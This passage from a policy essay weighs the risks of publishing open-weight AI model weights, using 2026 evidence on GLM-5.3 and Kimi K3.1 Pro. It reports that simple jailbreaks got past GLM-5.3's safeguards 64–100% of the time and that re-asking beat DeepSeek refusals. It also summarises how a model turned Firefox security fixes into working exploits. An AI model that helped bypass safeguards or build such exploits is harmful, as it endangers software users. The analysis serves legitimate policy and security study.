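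Rivalry between states is another reason. In a joint November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and replicate their abilities. Stealing the weights would have given them the models themselves. A state that stole weights would probably keep them secret, so the damage would come from that state catching up with its rival. An American company would not undo that damage by publishing a weaker model.

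Security also gives a developer time to test a model and decide what to do with it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated cyber exploits (working attacks on software flaws) from start to finish without human help. It gave the model only to trusted defenders, and a leak that month would have ended their head start over attackers. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic analysis, reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model.

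Step 1 is therefore too narrow, and a pledge that permits publication is still useful. But companies protect trade secrets without being asked, so the best reason for a government to seek a promise about weights is the danger to the public. Publication can create that danger too, so for that part of the pledge's purpose, whether the critics' argument succeeds still depends on how much harm publication does.

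### How much danger publication adds

It is literally true that publication makes weights available to everyone, but the harm depends on marginal risk, the danger that publication adds.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to assess the marginal risk of open models. An assessor identifies a specific threat, such as phishing, and works out how serious it would be without open models and how well existing defences handle it. The assessor then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, asks how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions behind the answer. For several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk, which does not show that the risk was low.

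The US government reached a similar position in July 2024, a week after Meta published Llama 3.1 405B. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, concluded that "current evidence is not sufficient" to justify restrictions on models with widely available weights. Matt O'Brien (2024) reported in the Associated Press article *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI* that the NTIA also wanted officials to keep monitoring the dangers and be ready to act if they grew. The agency's head, Alan Davidson, called this a more balanced view than the "strong narrative about risk" of a year earlier.

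Open-weight models have become far more capable since then, and several organisations have measured how far they trail closed ones. Epoch AI, an American research group that tracks AI progress, collects its findings in *Open-weight models*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and Britain's AISI have run their own evaluations. In the table, "cyber" means tests of offensive hacking ability.

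| Date | Measured by | Ability tested | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months on average |
| May 2026 | CAISI | General, for DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber, for GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

How far open models lag depends partly on the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of roughly four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train a model on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private results are probably a better guide. AISI thought its figures might slightly underrate open-weight models because it made no special effort to bring out their best performance.

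The risk from open models can rise even if the gap between them and closed models stays the same. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap in cyber ability had broadly held while open models had become more capable. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. On three new simulated networks with stronger defences than earlier ones, it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

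### Evidence from GLM-5.3

Z.AI's GLM-5.3, whose weights were released in August 2026, is the best-documented case of an open-weight model with dangerous abilities. Fasano and colleagues found that, like Mythos Preview, it was strong at building complete exploits on its own. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in showing that open ones are dangerous, but other testers also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was Irregular's best recorded result for an openly available model, though leading models still did better.

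Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, described an attack that cost about $1,000 in computing. Mozilla publishes security fixes for its Firefox browser before they reach users, and anyone can study a fix to work out the flaw it repairs. GLM-5.3 worked out flaws from the fixes for six recent Firefox releases and wrote working attacks. A victim only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files and steal passwords. Mozilla could remove much of this delay by shipping fixes faster, so part of the remedy is outside AI policy, but many other software projects have the same delay.

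How much GLM-5.3 added depends on the comparison. Mythos Preview had similar abilities about five months earlier, but only selected defenders could use it. The open models available just before GLM-5.3 were weaker. Kimi K3, which CAISI had found more capable than GLM-5.2, scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of how far a model gets in developing an exploit. Top American models averaged 76.2%, as Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. GLM-5.3 was a substantial gain for someone who could not get into a restricted programme or past a closed model's safeguards.

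Price also matters. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could make about seventy attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

Some evidence also comes from real attacks. The House Homeland Security Committee cited public reports that an attacker who breached several South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek also offers its models through its own servers, so the attack is better evidence about capable models with weak safeguards than about downloadable weights.

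The marginal risk of particular releases looks smaller in biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, so publishing it added little risk. But the absolute risk was not necessarily small, because the best models on this test, open and closed, scored within five points of a human expert's estimated score.

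### Safeguards that remain after publication

Marginal risk would be lower if safeguards survived publication, but most of the recent evidence is discouraging. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. AISI overcame DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by asking again a few times. The House committees put the cost of stripping GLM-5.3's safeguards at a few thousand dollars in computing.

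CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a more mixed assessment. The model's safeguards allowed help with developing exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did, but GLM-5.2 appeared more resistant to jailbreaking than other Chinese open-weight models.

Moonshot tried to limit the ability itself by cutting hacking data before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Such filtering tends to hold up better after release than refusal training, but AISI found that the model matched Claude Mythos 5 on simulated attacks. The filtering may have made the model less dangerous, but the model could still do things that only closed models could do six months earlier. One likely reason is that hacking draws on programming and planning, which developers want a model to be good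 at.

Defenders benefit from open-weight models too. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) compared models on defensive work such as writing rules that detect attacks. On each measure, scored from 0 to 1, the best open-weight model was within 0.04 points of the best closed one, although the typical closed model was usually ahead. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. For organisations with few security staff, Papadatos has the stronger argument, because they would gain little from a model they lack the people to run.

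For cyberattacks, step 2 is much stronger than when the NTIA reported in 2024. It is still weak for the many open-weight models that add little to those already available, and there is less evidence on other dangers.

### Was the gap a mistake?

A loophole usually means an accidental gap that lets someone escape a rule while following its wording. The White House published no account of its negotiations with the companies, so there is no direct evidence of what the drafters intended. Indirect evidence suggests that they knew about open release and left it out. Two senators had already asked Meta about its release policy, Meta had just published Llama 2, and the White House mentioned releasing weights in its fact sheet. In October 2023, three months after the companies signed, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to recommend how to manage the benefits and risks of open models,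 which suggests that the administration still considered the question open. That order led to the NTIA report. Ee and O'Brien proposed that the commitments do not cover release decisions because the companies disagreed, which also fits these facts. The Trump administration later took a clear position in the U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which called the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer".

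Drafters can fix an accidental gap by changing a few words, but a gap that reflects disagreement requires a new agreement. Wording alone can do little, since the Hiroshima code's sentence on secure storage omits the word "unreleased" and developers have kept publishing weights. Deleting the word from the White House text would probably have made little difference either.

GLM-5.3 shows that a rule limiting the release of weights would have to be part of the commitments on deployment. Stricter wording on security would not have stopped Z.AI from publishing the model's weights. Only the Seoul promise on deployment and thresholds could have, and Z.AI had missed the deadline for publishing its thresholds.

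The critics are right to fault the White House commitments as a whole, but wrong to call the word "unreleased" a loophole. The companies received public credit for safety promises that avoided one of the most important decisions about a model, whether to release its weights. Even if the omission was deliberate, it can leave the public poorly protected.

### The 2026 dispute over open models

The argument about publication became much more prominent in July 2026. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations signed Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Mistral were among the first signatories, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not. A later copy, Microsoft's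 *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 250 names, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon but still not Anthropic. Its signatories include ten of the sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments.

The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, that outsiders can find and fix flaws in open models, and that closed models can also be stolen or misused. They warn that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure. They want more computing power for researchers and start-ups, and they ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

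The letter is a good case against a general ban, which few of the critics discussed here want. It is less convincing about how to handle the riskiest releases. The signatories favour protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", but when a developer cannot recall a model, protections that wait for demonstrated harm come too late to prevent it. Testing before release could show a danger without anyone being hurt. The signatories praise testing in general but propose no test that a model should pass before publication.

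A year earlier, Özcan and colleagues had proposed a tiered approach that would include such a test. They noted that widespread catastrophic misuse had not yet occurred, but did not accept this as evidence of safety. Under their approach, a capable model would need the same kind of evidence whether its developer meant to sell access or publish the weights, but publication would require more of it.

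OpenAI joined the letter, but in August its president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models whose cyber skills are close to the best available, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. These positions are compatible if OpenAI wants most models to be open and the most dangerous to stay closed, which is roughly how it treats its own models.

In the House report of 20 November, the chairmen of the two committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, raised a different objection. They compared Chinese open-weight models with telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen argued that models are harder to trace than equipment because people can download, adapt and rename them. They listed Airbnb, Anysphere (which makes the coding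 tool Cursor) and DoorDash, which had also signed the industry letter, as examples of American users.

The chairmen wrote that the assumption that Chinese models stay "safely six months behind" no longer held in critical areas, and cited GLM-5.3's similarity to a closed model from five months before. But five months is close to six, and both Epoch AI and AISI found later in the year that the cyber gap had changed little. The lag is no longer safe because a model half a year behind can now do serious damage.

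The House report and the industry letter disagree about Chinese models but agree on much about American ones. The chairmen's recommendations begin with building an American alternative, and The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open-source models while publicising the risks of Chinese ones. Most of the chairmen's concerns are about dependence on Chinese suppliers and hidden behaviour in their models. An American model with GLM-5.3's abilities would avoid those problems but be just as useful to a criminal hacker.

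### What the repairs would have cost

The most direct fix is a condition that a company may not publish a model's weights if the model, after hostile retraining, exceeds a set level of danger. In July 2023 this would have restricted almost no open releases, since any threshold aimed at catastrophic harm would probably have allowed Llama 2. The number of companies willing to sign would have depended on who set the threshold. Meta accepted thresholds of its own making in Seoul ten months later, so it might have accepted them in 2023. It would have been much less likely to accept a threshold set by the government, and governments did not have one to offer.

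The same condition would limit openness more now. A threshold set at the ability to build complete exploits without help would probably have kept GLM-5.3's weights private, depriving defenders of a useful tool. It would not have bound Moonshot, which has signed neither set of commitments. Users who wanted an open model could have moved to Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the company that kept its promise would have lost business with little gain in safety. This is the best practical objection to a threshold in a voluntary pledge, and it weakens as more of the leading open-weight developers join.

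Limits on open release would also hinder some research. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) finds closed models generally unsuitable for research that evaluates, compares or interprets models, because their developers disclose too little. A threshold that restricted only the most dangerous models would leave researchers many others to study, but would reduce their access to the models whose risks most need studying.

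Requiring staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step before publishing the weights, would probably have lost few signatures in 2023, because it delays publication without forbidding it. Several companies have since staged their releases voluntarily. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.AI planned to delay publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November.

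GLM-5.3 shows the weakness of a short delay. Z.AI used its two weeks to work with security partners, yet Anthropic's researchers easily got past the safeguards the following month. Two weeks also gives defenders little time compared with the roughly five months that those with early access to Mythos Preview had. A longer delay would help defenders more but put the developer at a greater disadvantage, because rivals keep releasing models and an open-weight model loses much of its appeal once a better one appears. Staging also changes only the publication date unless the developer says in advance which result would make it keep the weights private.

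Outside testing before publication would deal with part of that problem, because people with no stake in the release would produce the results. CAISI and AISI showed that this is feasible in July 2026, when they evaluated Kimi K3 ahead of its planned weight release. They had no power to delay the release, and tests of a hosted model do not show what users could do by retraining it. Testers can measure that only if the developer gives them the weights or fine-tuning access in advance.

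White House commitment 1 already required testing by independent experts, so companies in 2023 would have taken on little extra by promising to finish that testing and publish the main results before releasing in-scope weights. A government veto would have been a much bigger demand, and open-weight developers would have had reason to stay away. The testing requirement would restrict openness mainly for universities and small companies, which might struggle to pay for evaluators or wait for them. Drafters could avoid most of this problem by requiring tests only for models that are close to or above the best existing open-weight model in a dangerous ability. Releasing a model well below that level adds little risk, but wrongly releasing one above it could do serious harm.
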